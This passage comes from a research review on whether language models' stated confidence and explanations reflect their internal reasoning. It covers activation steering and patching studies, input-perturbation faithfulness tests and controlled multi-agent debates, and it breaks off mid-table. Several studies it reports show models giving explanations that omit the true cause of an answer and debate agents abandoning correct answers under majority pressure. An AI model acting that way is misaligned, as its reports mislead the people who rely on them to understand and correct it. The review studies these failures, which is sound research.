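The last three rows come from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). Eikema, Ilia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question, measured how far each answer agreed with the others, and rewrote it with a matching hedge, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55 and "likely" for 0.55 to 0.7. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on the three question sets. Its hedges varied from question to question, so uniform hedging does not explain the gain.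 Some of the trained model's replies are odd but candid, such as one that named Bryan Elsley as the director of *Two of Us* and added that this was unlikely.

Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a number from the model's internal activity instead of writing a hedge, and it reached 0.81. A model can evidently carry information about how much its answers would vary without producing them all. Training may have added some of that information, though, because it changed the model itself as well as the part that predicts the number.

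Reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, are harder to assess. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* rates the hedging in each step of the reasoning and compares it with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. These are based on token probabilities, hidden states, and whether the model would continue the reasoning in a compatible way if it tried again. The paper's version of cMFG covers only the range of confidence that a model uses, so the baseline is no longer 0.5 and the results can't be compared with those in the table.

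The three estimates lead to different conclusions about the same reasoning. How decisive the wording was correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated continuations. A researcher who used only one of these estimates could therefore conclude that the models' wording follows their confidence fairly well, or that it hardly does, depending on which one they chose. The token-probability method doesn't produce a number between 0 and 1, so the researchers divided its result by eight and capped it at 1. A different divisor would also have changed the size of the gap.

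On a set of very hard expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered only 6% correctly. The wording of its reasoning conveyed an average confidence of 0.68, close to the 0.71 estimated from its hidden states, and both were far above its accuracy.

Training a model to reason made its wording a worse guide to its internal confidence. After such training, a version of Llama 3.1 8B sounded much less certain on graduate-level science questions, with average decisiveness falling from 0.80 to 0.46, while the hidden-state estimate of its confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Its score on the modified cMFG fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The model had learned to write hesitations and self-corrections even though its internal confidence had not dropped. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express their uncertainty made almost no difference to reasoning models. An agent in a debate might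 likewise write "this argument gives me pause" out of habit, without having become less confident.

All these comparisons test only the level of confidence. Testing the reasons requires some idea of what produces the number.

### Computed on request or stored with the answer

Kumaran and colleagues set out two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it only when asked for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer while producing it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked.

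The order in which a model processes text makes it possible to distinguish the two. At every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which it updates layer by layer (Gemma 3 27B, the main model in these experiments, has 62 layers). These activations can depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. In the main prompt, the question and Gemma's own earlier answer come first, followed by a line break, the instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon after which Gemma writes its rating. Nothing up to the line break mentions a rating. If the activations there influence the rating, Gemma must have started to evaluate the answer before reaching the instructions to rate it.

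One experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. The researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 correct answers it had rated "Almost certain" and over 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance", then subtracted one average from the other. Because all 50 answers were correct, the pattern reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but only in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the estimate moves from the line break to the colon. It had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

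The researchers next used patching, which involves corrupting the input and then restoring the original activations at one spot. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was, and Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same one token later recovered none.

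To test whether the line break stores an evaluation of the answer or only its content, which Gemma would evaluate later, the researchers swapped activations between questions. When an answer with a high rating received the line-break activations from a question with a low rating, its rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swapping in the other direction raised the rating. Inserting activations from any other question causes some disruption, so the researchers also swapped between questions with similar ratings as a control. Swaps between high and low ratings produced larger shifts than these control swaps.

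The last experiment, attention blocking, cut the connections through which one token gets information from another. With a short prompt for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting an irrelevant connection did. Blocking the colon's access to the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. These results suggest that the estimate passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

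With the longer prompt, cutting the connection between the colon and the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens of instructions between them. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from reading the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they allowed only the line break to read it, 40% still changed. Other tokens must therefore also pick up relevant information from the answer, and many of them come after the request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant mechanism but not the only one. The experiments show that the model stores part of its estimate in advance, but it may also compute part of it after the request.

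### What the stored estimate contains

A stated score could simply be a readout of how probable the model found the words of its answer. To test this, the researchers measured how much of the variation in Gemma's ratings they could predict from the token probabilities. Six summaries of these probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the highest, together explained 10% of it. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, the rating that Gemma had given to the same question in an earlier run explained 40%. (Another analysis in the paper puts the share that the line break explains at about 75%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but by either account the activations predict the ratings far better than the token probabilities do.)

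An agent that defended a high score by saying the answer came easily would therefore be citing a minor influence at best. The finding also matters for the first stage of Collaborative Calibration, which averages stated scores with scores based on token probabilities when the models agree on an answer. If GPT-3.5 resembles Gemma in this respect, the average combines two rather different quantities.

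In most of these experiments the model wrote only an answer and a rating. The exception was Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping at the line break worked much as they had in Gemma, but erasing the information there had no effect, apparently because the model had other copies. Activations throughout the written reasoning predicted the eventual rating, increasingly well towards the end. This suggests that an estimate can build up as a model writes, although Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation to study. Magistral's reasoning was about the question, though, and the prompt for the rating still ruled out any explanation.

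The internal estimate also seems to influence what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered multiple-choice questions and later saw the same questions with an option to abstain. They were more likely to abstain when their earlier confidence had been low. The confidence they had stated in a separate run helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of the answer options, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers steered Gemma towards higher confidence, it abstained less often. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models make up their stated scores when asked for them.

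The same study found that stated confidence and option probabilities each capture only part of a richer internal representation. That representation might include the reasons for doubt, which a single number between 0 and 1 can't. Nobody has yet shown that a model uses this representation when explaining a score.

### Scores that leave out what the model has stored

Other studies of models' internals give less reason to trust stated scores. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared two directions, or patterns of activation along which a quantity rises and falls. They found the first while models answered questions with no mention of confidence, and it predicted how often a model would get each question right in 50 attempts. They found the second while models rated, without answering a question, how likely they were to answer it correctly,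 and it predicted that rating.

If the models based their ratings on what they had stored about their chances of success, the two directions should overlap. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, from 1 for identical directions through 0 for directions at right angles to −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed below 0.04. This is weaker evidence of separation than it would be in a space with few dimensions, because with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions picked at random are close to right angles.

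The steering results are more persuasive. Moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along the second direction could raise its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86% or lower it to 18%. Miao and Ungar then built a procedure that reads a model's chance of success from its activations and steers the stated score to match. They report that this made calibration four to seven times better. If so, the model's original scores did not fully reflect the information in its activations.

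Asking for an answer and a rating together made the mismatch between confidence and accuracy worse. When the models only rated their confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy overlapped slightly in the later layers, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they had to solve the problem and rate their confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations that went with higher ratings tended to go with lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect", but the reversal could be due to the double instruction rather than to the reasoning. They say they took all activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

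The format in which a model expresses confidence also affects how much confidence it expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil could be in either the red or the blue box. In the uncertain stories, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words ("is" rather than "might be"), 27% of the time when it had the option of saying "I don't know", and 80% of the time when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

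Counting any score below 5 as uncertain was lenient, but part of the 80% may still be an artefact of the prompt. It asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes/no question and had it write the score without giving an answer, so a model that was sure the question could not be settled might reasonably have written 5. The study also covers only one small model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

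Measurements inside the model are harder to dismiss. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words such as "might". They then strengthened these features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the wording and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only one of the 241 errors in the numerical scores. In those 241 cases, the model had given the score 5 a probability of 0.95, and strengthening the features barely changed that probability.

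An agent that writes a rationale and then a score expresses its confidence in both words and a number. If the two depend on different signals, the agent could express genuine doubt in the rationale and still write 0.95. The rationale would then report the model's uncertainty better than the score does, but it would explain the score poorly.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated scores to a small group of components that push stated confidence up whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably, though the paper treats them as one part of a larger system for estimating confidence. This is compatible with a stored estimate of the kind Kumaran and colleagues describe. Gemma's ratings leaned towards the top of the scale, but a correct answer would still have received a higher rating than an incorrect one 71% of the time. A general upward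 push could therefore be acting on an estimate that varies with the answer. The push would be a real cause of nearly every score, but a rationale that only argued about neon or xenon would not explain it.

### Reasoning before the score

Evidence from larger reasoning models suggests that reasoning tends to improve confidence scores rather than interfere with them, which favors having agents write rationales before their scores. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models solve a problem step by step, reason about how confident they were, and then choose one of ten confidence classes. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

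On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129, against 0.042 for a reasoning model built on the same base. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72% and 73%, so the reasoning model was not better calibrated merely because it knew more. (In both of the paper's main tables, Qwen3 in its reasoning mode has exactly the same figures as QwQ, a different model, in every column. This looks like a copying error, and it puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.)

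To see when confidence changes, Yoon and colleagues interrupted one model at successive points in its reasoning and made it give an answer and a confidence class. The model answered "Cleisthenes" every time, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles instead, and rose again when it rejected him. Across many questions, the reasoning models became better calibrated as they reasoned. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and some got worse, which may partly explain why Miao and Ungar found problems in smaller models without reasoning training.

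This is compatible with the finding that reasoning training makes a model's wording a worse guide to its internal confidence. That finding concerns how hesitant the reasoning sounds at each step, while Yoon and colleagues compare the final stated score with whether the answer is correct. A model can express unwarranted doubt at every step and still give a sensible final score.

The improvement came mainly from reasoning about the problem. Removing the passages where a model explored alternatives and changed course made calibration noticeably worse. Asking a model to reason explicitly about its own confidence helped only a little, and several of the reasoning models rarely did so until the researchers forced them to. A confidence rationale is this second kind of reasoning. If the result carries over to debates, an agent's score may depend more on how it worked through the opposing argument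 than on what it writes about its confidence afterwards.

### If the rationale comes first

When a model states a score straight after its answer, the number seems to be largely settled before the model writes any explanation. A rationale written after the score can at best describe how the number arose. This would parallel Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding about answers, where a model's activity revealed a coming change of answer before the model had written any reasoning.

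An accurate description is possible, but the swapping experiment gives reason to doubt it. The transplanted activations lowered confidence in an answer for reasons that came from a different question. An estimate can evidently affect a score without being based on anything in the current question that would justify it.

The same technique could test rationales directly. A researcher could transplant activations from a question with a low rating into the question about neon and, if the score fell, ask the model why. The researcher would know that the transplant caused the drop, so if the model replied that it might be confusing neon with krypton, it would be making the reason up. Kumaran and colleagues asked only for ratings, not explanations.

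These findings don't show what happens in Collaborative Calibration, where the rationale comes before the final score. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested wrote no rationale before their ratings, and none of the studies of models' internal activity involved deliberation. Yoon and colleagues' procedure comes closest, since their models reasoned about confidence before stating it, but they worked alone. An agent in a debate has just read other agents' arguments and learned how many of them disagree, so it has more to consider than a model reviewing its own answer.

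Gemma rated answers it had produced itself, whereas a general agent in Collaborative Calibration is given both its answer and its original score. If the agent processes text as Gemma does, it may form its own estimate of whether the answer is correct as soon as it reads it, and that estimate could be well below the 0.75 stated in the prompt. Its final score might then be influenced by both numbers, and the agent would have no obvious way to report this in its rationale.

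To measure how much of the final score is settled before the rationale, researchers could rebuild the second stage with an open model. The original system's general agents all run on GPT-3.5, whose activations outsiders cannot record. Researchers would record the open model's activations after the agent has read the arguments, ratings and headcounts but before it writes anything, and again at the end of the rationale, then compare how well each set predicts the final score. If the early activations predicted it just as well, the rationale would have come too late to matter much. If the later ones predicted it clearly better, something would have changed while the agent was writing, and editing the rationale would show whether its wording was responsible.

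## Experiments that change the input and check the explanation

Researchers can test a model's explanation by changing part of what the model reads. If the output changes, that part was one of the causes, and they can check whether the explanation mentions it. Such a perturbation test doesn't require access to the model's activations, only to its text or, at most, the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The main studies tested explanations of answers, but the same approach could show whether an agent that lowers its confidence from 0.8 to 0.6 gives the real reason.

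### Planted hints and damaged reasoning

Two papers from 2023 shaped much of the later work. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always A. If a hint changed the model's answer and the written reasoning did not mention the hint, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the reasoning itself. They cut it short, added a mistake or replaced it with dots, then checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If it did, they took this as a sign that the answer had not depended on the reasoning.

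*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out gaps in both methods. A model can't be expected to report a hint it doesn't recognise. A model may also give the same answer despite a mistake in the reasoning because it could work out the answer from the question alone.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* repeated the hint test on three small open models, and at least 80% of the reasoning failed in every setting. Replacing the failing reasoning with three dots changed the answer in 60% of cases for one model and one type of hint. The paper counts this as faithfulness by another standard, but the two tests seem to measure different things, since reasoning can affect an answer without disclosing the hint that shaped it.

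The researchers also sampled the reasoning many times per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. They argue that a single piece of reasoning may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, and a user normally reads only one explanation. Their stronger evidence is that extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, so repeated sampling doesn't always produce a mention.

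Hint tests are also becoming less useful because newer models follow planted hints less often, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes. Headcounts may not have this problem. An agent that learns four others disagree has a good reason to take this into account, so headcounts should still affect stronger models' scores.

### Inserted words

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the Counterfactual Test in 2023. It inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. However, an explanation that repeats the whole question always passes, even though it doesn't show which words mattered.

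Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, closed the loophole with the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT). For each inserted word, they measured the impact I, which is how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers moved:

I = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the insertion. M is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The CCT is the correlation between I and M over many insertions, where Ī and M̄ are their averages:

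CCT = Σ (I − Ī)(M − M̄) / √[Σ (I − Ī)² × Σ (M − M̄)²]

A CCT of 1 would mean that mentions match impact perfectly, and a CCT of 0 means that the explanations mention influential words no more often than other words.

In one example, Llama 2 70B was told that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to judge the statement that the horses were scrawny. It gave a probability of 75.0% to "neutral" (the statement may or may not be true) and 23.6% to "contradiction". When the researchers described the horses as "joyous", these probabilities changed to 4.9% and 94.4%, which gives I = 0.70. The model explained that the horses were joyous, so not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation includes the word that changed the answer.

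The table shows Llama 2 70B's results when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Task | Answer-changing words the explanation omits | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which sentence defies common sense? (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

On the original test, the ECQA explanations look the most faithful, but they have the lowest CCT. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not these affect the answer.

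Siegel and colleagues also had the models explain before answering, which is closer to Collaborative Calibration, where the rationale comes before the score. Across three model sizes and three tasks, explaining first gave the higher CCT in only four of nine comparisons, so writing the reasons first evidently doesn't make them more faithful by itself.

If an explanation refers to an inserted word by a synonym, the CCT counts the word as omitted, and it counts even a passing mention as a reason. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) showed that the score also depends on how often the insertions change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation between mentions and changed answers is 0.60. If only 1.4% do, as happened with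 a large Qwen model on ComVE, the correlation falls to 0.17, although the explanations are just as good at picking out the words that change the answer.

Their alternative, F-AUROC, combines results from prompts for shorter and longer explanations. It measures how well mentions in the explanations separate the words that changed the answer from those that didn't, and it ranges from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. They studied 75 models, and the larger ones in each family scored higher on this measure. However, they point out that these were common-sense tasks, in which a model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find plausible. In a debate, the real reasons and the plausible ones may differ. "The opposing argument was sound" makes a better impression than "four others disagreed", and a model trained on people's ratings may have learned to give the first reason even when the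 second is the real one.

For a confidence rationale, I could simply be the change in the score. A later variant, Entropy-CCT, uses the change in the model's uncertainty.

### Whole concepts

A random adjective rarely matters to users, but an applicant's gender or a patient's symptoms may matter a lot, so Matton and colleagues altered whole concepts. A helper model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrote the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers then collected 50 responses to each version.

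They gave each concept two numbers. Its causal effect (CE) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the altered and original questions, which is zero if the answers are distributed identically and grows as they diverge:

CE = average over alterations of Σ P_altered(y) × log [P_altered(y) / P_original(y)]

Here y stands for each possible answer. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations, across all versions of the question, that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. Each question has few concepts, and 50 responses are a small sample, so a statistical model pools information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

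In one question, a rich man and a low-income man sign up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
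| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question was −0.34 because it always cited a concept that had almost no effect on its answers and never cited the one that mattered. GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned the men's wealth, which also had a considerable effect on its answers, but it still scored 0.72, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a serious omission.

GPT-4o's explanations here are a lot like confidence rationales. It almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was no clearer, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made it more cautious, perhaps because of safety training. An agent that attributes its low confidence to an ambiguous question could be leaving out a similar cause.

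On 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, the figures were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The estimates are imprecise (the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's 0.75 runs from 0.42 to 1.00), so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Changing one concept at a time can also produce impossible cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the method to medical records, and one altered patient was in her thirties but had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such a case may reveal little about how it responds to real ones.

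### Predicting what the model will do next

That team used a different test, in which a good explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. One model answers a question, say whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, then guesses how the first would answer about a patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is the resulting increase in accuracy, and the normalized version (NSG) divides this by the largest increase possible:

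NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, five predictors averaged 72.5% accuracy without explanations and 82.05% with them, so the explanations produced about a third of the possible improvement (NSG = 0.0955 / 0.275 = 0.35). The researchers took 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six of these are tables of real or realistic records, which avoids most of the impossible cases. Explanations helped predict the behavior of all 18 models, with NSG between 11% and 37%.

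Much of this benefit doesn't depend on the model explaining itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the drop ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack, but a plausible explanation from another model was about nine-tenths as useful.

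Roughly 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

NSG also depends on which related questions researchers choose, and honestly stating uncertainty doesn't improve the score. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice between two equal outcomes was arbitrary. This may well be true, but it doesn't help predict the next choice. To explain its confidence truthfully, a model might likewise have to write that 0.6 could as easily have been 0.65.

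The study found that a model's confidence label (high, medium or low) is a better guide to its explanation than to its answer. This is clearest in the pooled figures.

| Stated confidence | Simulatability gain | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Answers with low confidence were correct most often, but their explanations helped predictors least. Only about 2% of cases were labeled low confidence, and the gain from explanations differed little between high and medium confidence in the pooled data. The difference was larger for some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, whose gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. Explanations may help more at high confidence because a model is more confident when one or two features settle its decision, and such a decision is also easier to explain.

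This kind of test would also suit confidence rationales. A predictor could read an agent's rationale for a score of 0.6 and guess the score the agent would give if fewer agents dissented. If the rationale cited only a sound opposing argument, the predictor would expect the score to stay at 0.6. If the agent then gave 0.8, the rationale would have been misleading.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

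Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests only compare a model's outputs with one another, so at best they show that its explanations are consistent with its behavior. A model could pass even if one part of it produced the answer and another part, with no parameters in common, produced a matching explanation. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests, which suggests that the tests may not all measure the same property. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They say that it also measures only self-consistency.

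Siegel and colleagues reply that changing the input does reveal something about how a model reaches its output. If "joyous" shifts the probabilities, the decision depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect this. They add that looking inside a model isn't guaranteed to work either. One method was meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model represented a statement as true, but later work found that it often detected unrelated features.

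The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. A model might pass because a separate process happens to identify the causes correctly, and then there is less reason to expect the model to pass on new inputs. But if wealth changes the answer and the explanations never mention it, they leave out a cause, whichever parameters produced them. The same would be true of a confidence rationale that left out the headcount when the headcount changed the score.

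### A test for confidence rationales

The following illustration uses invented figures. A researcher picks 25 questions for which there is a reasonable case for a rival answer and rebuilds the last steps of Collaborative Calibration, where the prompt supplies the headcounts. Each agent defends an assigned answer, always starting from the same score. The researcher runs each question four times, with either one or four of the other five agents disagreeing, and with an opposing argument that is either sound or irrelevant. Everything else stays the same, including the supporting argument and the ratings. The 100 runs produce these average final scores:

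| | Irrelevant argument | Sound argument | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dissenter | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Four dissenters | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.69 | |

Going from one dissenter to four lowers the average score by 0.20, while replacing an irrelevant argument with a sound one lowers it by 0.02. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, each difference has a standard error of about 0.02, so replacing the argument may have no effect.

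People who don't know which run is which then read the 100 rationales and note the reasons each gives for its score. Of these, 90 cite the argument and 25 cite the headcount (some cite both). The headcount had ten times the effect, but the agents cited it less than a third as often.

This would show that the rationales are unfaithful as a group. At least 25 of the 50 rationales from runs with four dissenters must have omitted the headcount, the main cause of the low score. At least 40 of the 50 rationales from runs with an irrelevant argument must have cited that argument. An agent with one dissenter might write that it stayed confident because the opposing argument was weak, but a sound argument would have made almost no difference to its confidence.

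The readers have to record what a rationale gives as a reason, not everything it mentions, since agents may just repeat the prompt's phrase "group consensus". With only two causes, a correlation like that of Matton and colleagues can only be 1 or −1 (in this case −1), so it would be of little use here. A graded measure would require altering more causes, such as the ratings and the original score.

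Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If sound arguments lowered half of the scores by 0.15 and raised the other half by 0.11, the average would fall by only 0.02, even though the arguments affected every score. To rule this out, the researcher would have to run each question many times in each condition and compare the results question by question.

A reader who saw the rationale "the argument persuaded me" would conclude that a worse argument would have left the score near 0.8, but with a worse argument the score still fell to 0.61. The rationale could still describe a real step on the way to the score if the four dissenters made the agents take the opposing argument more seriously.

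Even then, the scores could still be reasonable. It can be sensible for an agent to lower its confidence because four of five others disagree, and the agent could give that reason in its rationale.

### Swapping rationales

The test with dissenters shows what moves the score, but not whether the rationale helps produce it. To find out, the researcher can take two runs on the same question with the same answer but different scores, say 0.60 with four dissenters and 0.80 with one. They first remove any numbers from the rationales, because a rationale that mentions 0.80 could simply supply the score. They then repeat the last call of the first run with the second run's rationale in place of its own. If the score rises from 0.60 to about 0.80, it follows the text, and if it stays at 0.60, it depends on something else.

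A reworded version of the agent's own rationale would be a useful control. If rewording changes the score as much as swapping does, the score depends on the phrasing rather than the reasons. Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginnings of models' reasoning to test whether the wording carried a hidden code that helped the models reach their answers, and concluded that any such code was not an important source of accuracy.

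If the last call contains only the published prompt and the two runs had the same original score, only the rationales and random variation could make their final scores differ. Swapping the rationales is more informative if the call also includes the earlier conversation, because it then tests whether the final score follows the new rationale or the old headcounts and arguments.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting a model's reasoning changed its answer most often when the model had split the question into parts and answered each separately. This fits the idea that a model relies more on a text when it has less other information to use.

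A rationale that passes the swap test affects the score, but it may not give the real reason for it. For example, a sentence calling the opposing argument sound can lower the score even if the agent wrote that sentence only because four others disagreed. Siegel and colleagues make the same distinction. Their "explanatory" faithfulness requires only that the explanation reflect how the model decided, while "causal" faithfulness also requires the output to depend on the explanation. A true rationale can also fail the test. If an agent truthfully writes that it lowered its score because four others disagreed, and the last call's input also includes the headcount, swapping the rationale may not change the score.

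## Controlled debates: what changes an agent's mind

Several research teams have rerun debates with possible causes removed, which is the test needed to explain why the agent went from 0.8 to 0.6. They take an agent that has already answered a question, vary what it learns about the other agents, and check whether it changes its answer. Few of the teams look at confidence scores, but their results show how often agents change their minds because of arguments, because of the number of agents holding each answer, or for neither reason.

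### Other agents' answers and other agents' reasons

Hao and colleagues had their five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those questions, each agent answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer: once with only a request to reconsider, once after also seeing the other four agents' choices, and once after seeing their written reasoning as well.

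The researchers sorted the 5,200 cases by how little information was enough to change the answer.

| What was enough to change the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| The others' choices | 960 | 18.5% |
| The others' choices and reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |
| Nothing (same answer in every run) | 1,687 | 32.4% |

In an ordinary debate, many of the 1,923 changes in the top row would look like persuasion. When agents saw the others' choices, 2,436 of them changed their answers, but 55% of these had also done so when reconsidering alone. If such an agent credits the majority for its new answer, it may be explaining a change it would have made anyway.

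The table doesn't show whether choices matter more than reasoning. An agent that either one would have persuaded is counted under choices, and no run showed agents the reasoning without the choices. The 487 cases therefore include only agents that changed their answers when reasoning was added. If one of these agents said an argument had changed its mind, it would have good grounds, since nothing else it was shown had done so. But the arguments didn't improve accuracy overall. They moved 146 agents from a wrong answer to the right one, 166 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

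Another experiment varied how many agents supported the correct answer, without showing any arguments. Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had answered wrongly and stuck to their answers when reconsidering alone, and showed them invented choices from four other agents. When none of the four had the correct answer, 5.6% of the agents ended up with it. The figure rose to 14.0% with one correct choice, 61.2% with two, and 89.2% with three. The number of supporters made a large difference, but the agents weren't only counting, because most of them picked the correct answer when the others were split two against two.

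Headcounts also predicted which agents would abandon a right answer. Of 1,466 agents that had the right answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, 295 switched to a wrong one after seeing the others' choices. Four features of those choices, such as the size of the largest group behind a wrong answer, predicted the switches with an AUROC of 0.79. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked agent that switched gets a higher predicted risk than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Four other features, including the agent's own confidence, had an AUROC of only 0.48. The agents' stated confidence was of little use for prediction because it was nearly always high, averaging 99.5 out of 100 for correct first answers and 97.2 for wrong ones.

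Hao and colleagues also told agents to change an answer only for a concrete reason, and never merely because others disagreed. Among the 294 correct agents most at risk of giving in, the share that did so fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, so many still adopted wrong answers despite being told to find a concrete reason first. In a test that didn't use the correct answers to choose the agents, the instruction suppressed helpful changes as well as harmful ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

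### Irrelevant and wrong arguments

If agents respond to the quality of an argument, an irrelevant argument should have little effect. Hao and colleagues tested this on 500 cases, selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. The prompt presented the correct answer as the model's own earlier answer, then showed a message from one other agent that had chosen a wrong answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

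| Content of the message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
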